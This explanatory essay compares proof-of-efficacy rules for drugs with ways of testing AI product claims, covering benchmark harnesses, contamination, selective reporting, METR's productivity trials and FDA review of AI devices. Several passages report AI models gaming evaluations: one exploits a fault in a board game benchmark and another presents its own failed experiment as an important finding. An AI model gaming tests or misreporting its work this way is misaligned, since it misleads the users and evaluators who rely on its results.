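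The interval applies only to the kind of text sampled. If all 300 passages came from academic papers, a marketing agency can't use it to judge how well the detector works on marketing copy. If 40 percent of the text customers submit is academic and 60 percent is marketing copy, and the detector gets only 53 percent of the marketing copy right, as Workado's did on non-academic AI text, its accuracy for customers is 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 53, or 71 percent, far below the bottom of the interval. A larger test of the same kind doesn't help. With 30,000 academic passages and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to between 97.8 and 98.2 percent, so the advertised figure would look more reliable but be just as wrong for marketing copy.

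The 300 passages also have to be reasonably independent. If the company took ten from each of 30 papers, and the detector tends to get all of a paper's passages right or all of them wrong, the test provides closer to 30 independent results than 300.

A detector has perhaps half a dozen important kinds of text to handle, and its maker could test it on 300 passages of each. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of tasks. If somebody listed 1,000 kinds of task and graders checked 300 answers for each, they would have to grade 300,000 answers for every new version. The average score would still mislead any customer whose mix of tasks differed from the test's.

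### A comparison group

Researchers can easily assign an AI assistant at random, as they would a drug in a trial. They can randomly choose which workers get to use it, or which half of each worker's tasks it can be used for. Workers will know when they are using the assistant, whereas a placebo keeps patients from knowing whether they are getting the drug, so enthusiasm or suspicion may affect the results. People can still grade the finished work without knowing who had help.

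The result of a test also depends on what the seller compares the model with. An assistant may be faster than a person working alone but no faster than a person with a search engine or last year's model. An approval agency would have to decide which of these a new model must beat. Drug companies often compare a drug with a placebo. The closest equivalent for AI would be a worker without AI, but few office workers are in that position now.

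### Doctors and insurers

After a regulator approves a drug, doctors can still decline to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute credits these checks with catching products that regulators didn't examine strictly enough. No trial can settle whether a result from several thousand strangers applies to a particular patient, but a doctor can take into account, for example, that the patient is 85 and has bad kidneys.

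Nobody vets a chatbot on behalf of the person who opens it. Large companies have purchasing departments, but British immigration officials and Texas hospitals also had staff to vet what they bought, and both relied on accuracy figures that later came into doubt. The AI Now Institute thinks such checks need much more development for AI. A hospital's liability insurer could, for example, refuse to cover a drug-dosing assistant that nobody has tested on children, but it would need to see the test results. Doctors can second-guess the FDA partly because trial results are published, while the evidence required by the FTC's rule normally stays in the seller's files.

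### One model with two scores

Even a well-designed benchmark can give very different results for the same model, depending on the setup. ARC-AGI-3, created by ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

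The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, describes both setups. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model remembers only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted harness also uses features built by the developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

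The earlier Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the adapted one.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its plans after every move because the harness discarded its private reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that customers get in its own products.

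OpenAI is right that a company testing how well its product works should be able to give the model the memory customers will have, just as drug companies test a drug at the dose patients will take. A claim to be better than a rival is different because it depends on how both models were tested. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every developer alike. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on that harness, ahead of Astra. OpenAI could therefore truthfully advertise a perfect score on its own setup while Anthropic truthfully advertised a higher score than OpenAI's on the standard one.

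A seller can easily fix this by stating the test setup next to the score. When OpenAI launched the first Astra, it announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published both this score and a lower one the same day. Anyone who followed the benchmark could find the lower score, but few customers follow benchmarks.

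A buyer also shouldn't read too much into either number, because the users who complained about loops and odd questions were using a model with a perfect score. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

### Equal scores and unequal work

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and has people grade the output by the standard it expects of employees. In November 2026, Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks and Fable averaged 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the full standard on any task.

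A score of 65 percent means the work met 65 percent of the items on the graders' list, and those may be the easy ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round in October. The first GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager would have had to throw out that result, however many other items the report got right.

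Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what a person can do. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test. An index adds another problem because it averages over abilities that a customer may not need. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the first GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

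Whoever builds a benchmark decides which kinds of work it measures. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where they think the most advanced models are most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A city council choosing an assistant would learn little from the overall ranking, and a software company could wrongly conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model for its work.

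The October round of Epoch's own test had only 11 tasks, so a single task on which one model scored 100 and the other scored zero would change the gap between them by about nine points. Epoch also wrote the tasks, and the models might rank differently on another employer's tasks. The 17-point gap is good evidence that models tied on an index can differ in how well they work, but it is weak evidence of how much better Fable would be for other employers.

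One clear success in the exercise was basic chart-making, which Epoch dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. An employer with a specific job and a known standard for it can find out whether a model meets that standard, which is about as close to proof of efficacy as a buyer needs.

### Leaked questions and selected results

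Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model can sometimes pass a test by reproducing memorized answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmark questions and their solutions appear. Researchers call this contamination.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested whether models had memorized material from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. They gave models a description of a software bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the software. The best model named the right file up to 76 percent of the time for projects in the benchmark, but no more than 53 percent for projects outside it. This difference is what one would expect if models had memorized part of the material, though some of it could arise because the benchmark's projects are better known. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on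 SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes, and that many of the problems they failed had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

Keeping test questions hidden helps, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on earlier versions of the puzzles, explains that the organization reports top scores only on tasks it keeps out of public view. Even hidden tasks need care, because a company's model has to receive the questions to answer them. An agency that kept a secret collection of invoices would have to run the tests itself or trust the firms not to save them.

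Models can also exploit faults in a test. GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch's board game benchmark, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch has begun to audit other people's benchmarks. In one batch of eight, it judged one sound and three flawed, and couldn't get enough information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Eight is a small sample, but a regulator who required companies to publish scores on well-known tests would probably include some flawed tests.

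Selective reporting can mislead buyers even when every test is sound. A popular website that ranks chatbots by users' votes let companies withdraw results they didn't like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

A company can raise its advertised score by testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose it tests ten variants on 300 questions, each variant has a true accuracy of 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 points. The best of the ten scores lies about 1.5 standard errors above the average, so the company could expect to advertise more than 83 percent for a model that is no better than the other nine. It can gain even more by choosing among benchmarks, since models' performance differs more from one subject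 to another. Mowshowitz describes the charts in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement as "somewhat selected", and adds that companies always do this.

In medicine, researchers must register a trial and its main outcome before they know the result. An AI company could similarly name the benchmark, model version and settings in advance, and publish the score whatever it was. This would cost almost nothing and would work under either an approval rule or the FTC's rule. Registering trials and publishing every result would also have exposed POM Wonderful's unfavorable trials.

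### Trials with people

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known controlled trial of AI at work, which METR ran. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks their projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the coding program Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR recorded their screens and paid them $150 an hour.

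Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. Economists and machine learning experts had both predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent.

The trial had a stated use, a measured outcome, known versions of the software, a defined group of workers and a random comparison, which is everything a drug trial needs. It was also small, and its result applied to experts working on large projects they already knew well, where they had the least to learn from AI. Beginners might have gained a lot. But the trial shows that a general-purpose model can be properly tested, and it confirms that a survey of users' impressions, like Microsoft's, can point in the wrong direction.

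METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it reported that AI now seemed to save time, about 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Neither result was statistically clear, since both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR didn't trust the figures and suspected that the real savings were larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

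Supporters of trials face a new difficulty because fewer people agree to work without an AI product as it improves. Drug researchers have the same problem when patients suspect they are getting a placebo, but those patients usually can't get an unapproved drug outside the trial. METR lacked that advantage. A trial before sale would give AI researchers some of it, although the comparison group would still want to use earlier models already on sale.

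A medical trial shows why researchers need to include people in these tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three AI models or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than the comparison group. These users often left out important details or didn't pick out the right suggestion from the model's answer.

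The company that advertises "answers drug-dosing questions correctly" could therefore have an excellent test of its answers and still sell a product that doesn't help parents.

### How old the results are

METR published its first trial in July 2025, only about a month after the developers finished, but by then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than four months old and Anthropic had released its successor in May. The medical trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A first version of the paper appeared in April 2025, when the model was 11 months old. The journal version came out in 2026, when the model was 21 months old and most hospital staff no longer used it.

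Tests without human participants can keep up with model releases. Epoch published its October results while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were still current, and graded their replacements within days of GPT-6.2 Astra's release. ARC Prize had results on launch day.

An approval rule would ensure that the model on sale was the one tested, but only by delaying its release until the trial ended. That delay could be reasonable for a dosing assistant but would be clearly unreasonable for a program that drafts emails.

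Old trials keep some of their value. The 19 percent slowdown METR measured is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and it doesn't refute a current productivity claim. But the finding that skilled people badly misjudge whether AI saves them time should stay relevant for longer, because people change more slowly than models.

Companies could also combine slow trials with fast tests by using a test score as a substitute outcome, as some cancer trials do with tumor shrinkage. If a trial with people showed that a certain score on a fixed set of dosing questions predicted fewer mistakes by nurses, the company could rerun the questions for each new version and repeat the trial only occasionally. Epoch's results are a reason not to assume this link without evidence, and so is the medical trial, in which models that were right 95 percent of the time didn't help the people using them.

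### Which claims a seller can test

The answer depends on what the seller has claimed, much more than on whether the model underneath is general-purpose.

| Claim | What a good test requires | Can a seller test it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Catches 95 percent of billing errors" | A random sample of invoices like the customers' own, with known errors | Now |
| "Scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3" | The score, with the model version, settings and harness stated | Now, but the test supports no wider claim |
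| "Makes programmers 30 percent faster" | A randomized trial with a stated kind of programmer and task | Now, though the result may soon be out of date |
| "Fixes more bugs than its nearest rival" | The same bugs for both products, and judges who accept the fixes | With agreed rules on the setup and on what counts as fixed |
| "Resolves 90 percent of support requests" | A random sample, followed up with customers | With an agreed definition of "resolved" |
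| "Does the work of an accountant" | A list of an accountant's tasks, with a pass mark for each | Task by task, if accountants agree on the list, but not as a whole |
| "Good at almost everything" | A list of everything, and a weight for each item | No |

The claims in the middle of the table would move up if there were agreed methods for testing them. An industry group or a government laboratory could define a resolved request in a few months, and companies could then no longer justify counting customers who gave up as resolved. The claim that a model can replace an accountant is harder to test, because part of the job is noticing problems that nobody listed. The last claim will stay at the bottom however good the models become, because it is too broad to test. A developer can still break it into smaller claims, for example by marketing its assistant for tax forms based on evidence of how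 well it handles them.

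## What proof before sale has achieved and cost in medicine

Drug companies have had to prove efficacy before sale for more than sixty years. The best-known study of that rule concluded that it cost patients more than it saved them, but that conclusion depends on how well doctors can judge for themselves whether a drug works. The record for AI is shorter, but the FDA does review some medical AI before companies can sell it, often on much weaker evidence than it requires for a drug.

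### The missing drugs

American companies introduced about 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of the drop the 1962 law had caused and what it had cost patients.

He first estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that the number of drugs they want to sell depends on the size of the market, which they judge from prescription sales and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Each year they close part of the gap between the drugs they want and the drugs they have already introduced:

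new drugs this year = 0.67 × (drugs wanted − drugs already introduced)

Peltzman estimated the 0.67 figure and the effect of market size from data for 1948 to 1962. His model explained about 80 percent of the variation in the number of new drugs over that period, including a fall from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. When he entered the market figures for later years, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. He attributed the entire shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

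A missing drug is a loss only if it would have been worth its price. Economists measure this by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. Peltzman used prices and market shares to estimate that one year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million annually before the law and $9.9 million after it, a drop of $42 million a year. Because people use a drug for years, he added up the future losses, discounting them at 10 percent a year, and got $420 million for every year the law was in force.

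Some of the earlier surplus might not have been real, because companies could exaggerate what their drugs did. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been fooled, they would have found out and stopped prescribing the drugs. But drugs introduced just before the law had 8.3 percent of their markets after four years, the same share as after one. Their prices fell only slightly compared with those of older drugs. Even when he attributed this decline to exaggerated claims, he found only $0.4 million of waste in the first year. The net loss was between $330 million and about $400 million a year, depending on how long a drug stays useful.

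Peltzman then added about $50 million because fewer new drugs meant less price competition. To check doctors' judgment, he also estimated waste from the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, which suggested that the law might have saved patients $56 million a year. The overall loss was still roughly $300 million to $400 million on drug purchases of about $5 billion. He compared this loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent.

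### Whether doctors would have noticed

The calculation assumes that doctors and patients learn a drug's value within four years of using it. Congress passed the efficacy rule partly because it doubted this. Many patients would recover without treatment, so a doctor who gives them a drug may credit it with their recovery. Doctors kept prescribing diethylstilbestrol long after a study had found it useless. A drug like that would have looked like a success in Peltzman's data because it kept selling.

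Peltzman had some evidence that experienced buyers agreed with ordinary ones. In the fourth year after their introduction, the drugs from just before the law made up 11.8 percent of hospitals' purchases in their categories, close to the 13.6 percent elsewhere. After one year the gap had been much wider, at 5.6 percent in hospitals and 14 percent elsewhere, which looked as if expert hospital committees were avoiding useless drugs. Peltzman thought the hospitals had just been slow to buy them. By the fourth year, the hospitals may also have been relying on the same impressions as everybody else.

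Peltzman's main estimate also leaves out the products most likely to have been wasteful. It covers only drugs with new active ingredients. Before the law, companies introduced about seven times as many other products, mostly combinations of existing drugs. The American Medical Association criticized many combinations because only one ingredient treated a given symptom. Peltzman found no sign that sales of these products fell as doctors gained experience with them, but he acknowledged that the law might have helped their buyers. Fixed combinations such as Panalba did badly in the government's efficacy review.

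### A comparison with Britain

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had treated the law as the only possible cause of the shortfall. Companies might already have made the easiest discoveries. Better science might have led them to run more expensive safety tests even without the law. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and one economist argued that it would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

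Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20 percent of drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 accounted for only 5.5 percent. The drop was evidence against the FDA's suggestion that the number of important drugs hadn't fallen.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies had the same scientific knowledge and had also seen the harm thalidomide caused, but they didn't have to prove efficacy until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per $100 million of inflation-adjusted research spending.

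| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research became about six times less productive in the United States and about three times less productive in Britain. Something besides the American law was clearly making drugs harder to find. The study assumed that the whole British decline had other causes, and that these also affected the United States. On that assumption, tighter regulation multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was a little over a third of the total increase.

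The estimate may be too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and its companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. However, the British figures start only in 1960, so they show little of the trend before the law. The steep British drop after 1970 fits the theory that requiring proof of efficacy raises costs, but it could have other causes.

This estimate of the law's effect is more believable than Peltzman's, but narrower. It shows that regulation made new drugs more expensive to develop, but not whether the extra tests were worth the money to patients. Neither study isolates the effect of the efficacy rule, because the 1962 law also gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval. The average wait for a decision rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. A rule that required proof but kept a firm deadline might have cost much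 less.

### What the evidence was worth

In a footnote, Peltzman himself described how the law might have helped the drug industry. If many drugs were useless, buyers would want an independent tester. But a private tester that sold its results to doctors would lose money when those doctors shared them, and buyers might not trust a tester paid by the drug companies. Government certification could solve this problem, and it might raise demand for new drugs enough to outweigh the cost.

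Sales didn't rise that way. Each new drug won about the same share of all prescriptions after the law as before it. But much of the value of a good trial doesn't appear in sales of the new drug. A trial can lead a doctor to keep prescribing an older, cheaper drug, help an insurer decide what to pay for, or keep another researcher from repeating a failed idea. Peltzman looked for a gain in sales of older drugs and found none, but neither he nor Grabowski and colleagues tried to value what later researchers learned. If that knowledge was worth a few hundred million dollars a year in 1970, it would have offset most of the loss.

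### Generic drugs and a vaccine

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) looked for cases where the cost of waiting for the FDA is easier to see. One was generic drugs, copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Doctors already know what these drugs do, so delaying a copy protects hardly anyone from a useless product. In 2015 the typical application for a generic drug took 42 months. According to FDA figures that Mulligan cites, generics cost only 6 percent less than the original when one company made them, but 48 percent less when two did.

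In 2017 the FDA began to give priority to drugs with little competition. Monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73, and inflation-adjusted drug prices, which had risen over the previous two years, fell slightly. Prices fell faster in the two years after 2019, when approvals slowed, so other factors were also affecting them. Mulligan estimated that the net gain from easier entry between 2012 and 2020, after allowing for weaker incentives to invent new drugs, was a little over 1 percent of the profits a drug earns under patent.

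The other case was the COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna manufactured its first batch for trials by February 7, 2020, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. Mulligan calculated what a six-month delay would cost the United States. Counting only deaths, he estimated about $470 billion, assuming that the vaccine would prevent 90 percent of 250,000 deaths over the six months and valuing each at $2.1 million because most victims were old or ill. When he included closed businesses and canceled activities, the total ranged from $680 billion to more than $2 trillion.

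These are good reasons to review applications quickly, but weaker reasons to stop requiring proof. Mulligan's calculation assumes a vaccine that works, but nobody knew in February 2020 that Moderna's did, and it took a large trial to find out. Mulligan also reports that a 1992 law, which charged drug companies fees in return for faster reviews, brought patients large benefits with little loss of safety. At least part of the loss Peltzman measured therefore came from slow reviews, which Congress could speed up without giving up proof of efficacy.

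### How far the drug figures apply to AI

We can't estimate from these studies what a similar rule would cost for AI. An AI company may release a new version within weeks of the last, so a 27-month wait would make most of its products obsolete before anyone could buy them.

The tests, on the other hand, could be much cheaper than in medicine. One estimate quoted by Grabowski and colleagues put the cost of developing a drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. Companies dropped drugs that couldn't earn back that much. The invoice firm could test its program on a few hundred invoices for a tiny fraction of that, and would be unlikely to abandon the product because of the expense. Most of the harm to software like this would come from waiting in the queue.

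The benefit of requiring proof would also usually be smaller for AI than for drugs. A business that buys a bad invoice program loses some money, while a patient who takes a useless drug may miss a treatment that works. Peltzman assumed that buyers learn from experience, which is more reasonable for a coding assistant than for drugs, though not for a text detector.

### When a claim turns software into a medical device

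Companies already need the FDA's permission before selling some medical AI products. The agency regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on the software's intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists what Congress has excluded, such as software for hospital administration, keeping patient records, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Congress also excluded some software that advises doctors, as long as the doctors can check the basis for its advice.

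A company's choice of words can therefore decide whether it needs permission. An app that analyzes the sound of a person's breathing at night may be a wellness product if the company advertises that it "helps you build better sleep habits". If the company advertises that the same app "detects sleep apnea", it is offering to diagnose a disease and needs to satisfy the FDA first. The company that advertises "answers drug-dosing questions correctly" would probably need authorization to sell its assistant to parents, but might not if it sold only to pharmacists and showed them where each answer came from.

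Companies can't always avoid FDA review by describing their products in softer words. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which called its wristband's blood pressure estimates a wellness tool. The FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device and Whoop had been selling it without authorization.

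The FDA has since loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors. It also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that meets the definition of a device, a policy that the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) calls "enforcement discretion". So the FDA does not check every AI claim about health, and a general assistant that makes no medical claims can answer medical questions without review.

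### Clearance by similarity

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,247 in an earlier count, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. Most help doctors read scans or other medical tests. The FDA finds the devices by searching its public records for AI-related terms, so the list isn't complete. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the listed devices used generative AI, which writes text or creates images.

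Very few of these products went through anything like a drug approval. The FDA sorts devices by risk and usually puts AI in the middle class. A company can get such a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Reviewers compare the two devices' intended use, technology and performance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices in the earlier count, or 96 percent, had been cleared this way. Only the riskiest devices normally need full approval with clinical evidence.

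Clearance by similarity lets a company rely on what an earlier company has proved, so it works only if an earlier company did prove it. If the first program in a line never had to show that it helped doctors find more tumors, its successors can match it without showing that either. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the original program finds 90 percent of fractures, and reviewers accept each new one if it is no more than two percentage points worse than the last. After five rounds, a program that finds 80 percent could be on sale.

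In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that the method makes no sense for AI. Two catheters with the same shape and material will probably behave alike, but two AI models built for the same purpose may have learned from different patients and make different mistakes, which nobody can detect by comparing their descriptions. Even ordinary software can fail when a company assumes it will work as it did before. Kim cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients in the 1980s after its maker reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one.

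The FDA does look at performance tests, so Kim goes a little too far in describing the route as designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing. But many companies have supplied little clinical evidence. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, summarized in *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, examined 903 AI devices. The researchers found a report of a clinical performance study for about 56 percent of them. For another 24 percent, the company stated that it hadn't done one, and for the remaining 20 percent or so the answer was unclear. Only 12 devices had evidence from a randomized trial. Fewer than a third had separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter had results by age.

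The small number of randomized trials isn't alarming in itself. A company that says its program finds broken wrists needs only scans with known diagnoses to test that claim, unless it also claims that patients recover better. The missing clinical studies are more worrying, although some devices, such as those that only sharpen an image, may not need them. The FDA may also have seen tests that never appeared in the public records, but a doctor who wants to know how well the product works can't see those tests.

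### Plans for later versions

The FDA's device rules are written for products that stay much the same after they go on sale. A company that changes its device must often apply again, unless the change follows a plan that the FDA approved along with the product. This "predetermined change control plan" describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test each one. The device must still be safe and effective after each change.

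Suppose a company sells a program that looks for lung tumors. Under its plan, the company might retrain the program on new scans every six months, test each version on the same hidden set of 2,000 scans, and release it only if it finds at least as many tumors with no more false alarms. The FDA would have agreed to the test in advance, so patients could get a better version the day it passed. This is medicine's best answer to the complaint that requiring approval would keep companies from updating AI products.

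It works less well for a product built on another company's general-purpose model, because the device maker may not know when or how the developer will change the model. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether contracts or technical controls could help. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also suggested letting model developers voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could use in their applications. The FDA would still judge the finished device rather than the underlying model, much as the AI Now Institute recommends.

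### A board exam for AI

The August paper proposed a new way to test generative AI. The FDA's older methods suit software that gives a predictable output for each input. A medical chatbot can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so no company can test every case. Medical schools similarly can't show a student every patient she will meet, so they give her exams, supervise her work, and let her practice within limits.

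The FDA is considering the same approach for AI. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safe behavior, communication, and performance with different kinds of patients. A device that passed would then need some testing under realistic conditions, and the amount would depend on how independently it acts and how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

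In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) lists the kinds of realistic test under discussion. The company might run the dosing assistant on questions that hospitals received last year, or have pharmacists grade its answers. It could also try a "shadow deployment", in which the assistant answers real questions as they come in but nobody acts on its answers. Actors could play worried parents and ask it for help. In the most demanding test, the company could follow real users and see what happened to them.

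The tests with people matter most. The AI models in the British medical trial described earlier would have done well on an exam, but they didn't help the people using them. Tests with actors playing patients might have revealed the problem, as long as the actors behaved like confused members of the public and didn't list every symptom in order.

The FDA also has to decide what counts as a pass. It suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician". This seems fair, since patients already depend on doctors who make mistakes, but a model as accurate as the median doctor could still be more dangerous than a thousand median doctors. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second doctor may catch what the first one missed. If an AI model gives the wrong dose for patients with kidney disease, it may do so in every hospital that uses it.

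Lenz thinks the plan is mostly familiar, since the exam and the realistic tests resemble steps that device makers already take. The hard part is still choosing the sample size and the passing score, and she points out that the FDA hasn't explained how a company should set that score for a product whose output varies. Some lawyers also question whether the agency has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

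The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a request for comments, so it changes nothing yet, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new powers. More than 500 comments had arrived by the fall, offering conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it operates and the consequences of a mistake, but warns that a badly designed system could delay patients' access to useful tools. When the FDA last started with a discussion paper on AI, in 2019, its main guidance took years to follow. Hospitals were already using generative software, such as Pieces' patient summaries, by 2024.

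### Checking after the sale

The August paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale if the company promises closer monitoring afterward. A good argument for this is that a company can learn about some problems only by watching the product in use. Tests before sale use data from past patients, often at a few hospitals. The program may do worse on a different scanner or with older patients, and it may get worse as medical practice changes.

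Monitoring can also be quick when hospitals eventually learn the correct diagnoses. Suppose the lung program found 95 percent of tumors in its original test, and a group of hospitals confirms 200 tumors a month by other means. The program should miss about 10 of them. If its success rate drops to 90 percent, it will miss about 20, which is too many to attribute to chance, so the hospitals would know within a month or two that something was wrong.

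But they would have to look for tumors that the program had missed. If doctors investigate only the patients it flags, they will see its false alarms but overlook its worst mistakes. Somebody also has to pay for the checking and have the power to stop sales. Kim doubts that the FDA would do this reliably, because it has a poor record of monitoring products and acting in time. He sees the shift toward monitoring as a way to weaken an already weak review. His alternatives include regulating medical AI as a drug and creating a new FDA center for it. Regulating it as a drug would bring controlled trials, but also the costs and delays that economists have been measuring since 1973.

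Lenz has seen the FDA offer to accept data collected after sale before, but says it has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. That reluctance may be wise for a product like the dosing assistant, because monitoring would detect its mistakes only after they had harmed patients. For a program that gives a radiologist a second opinion, it would probably be reasonable to accept a smaller test before sale in exchange for careful monitoring afterward.

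### Whether the claims became more truthful

The clearest sign that drugs improved is in a part of Peltzman's study that he thought unimportant. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he counted a drug as ineffective if the reviewers doubted that it worked for any of its uses. By this measure, 8 of the 80 drugs evaluated from 1960 to 1962 were ineffective (10 percent), compared with 2 of the 94 evaluated from 1964 to 1970 (about 2 percent). He put other drugs in a separate group because they seemed to have a cheaper alternative.

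Peltzman gave little weight to the change. A difference as large as the one across all his groups would occur by chance about one time in 15. He also found that waste had fallen only in proportion to the overall value of new drugs, so patients got fewer bad drugs mainly because they got fewer drugs. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but the share of products that don't work is more relevant to whether sellers' claims are true, and that share fell by about four-fifths in this small sample. The drug efficacy review is consistent with this drop, since it found that thousands of older claims lacked adequate support.

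No similar comparison exists for AI devices. By 2025 companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the *JAMA Network Open* study, typically a little over a year after authorization. However, a recall may have nothing to do with exaggerated claims, and a device that performs worse than advertised may never be recalled. The review requires a company to commit to an intended use and leaves a public record that customers can compare with the advertising. That probably discourages invented products like Active Listening. It is less clear that the review makes accuracy figures more reliable, since so many companies reported no clinical study.

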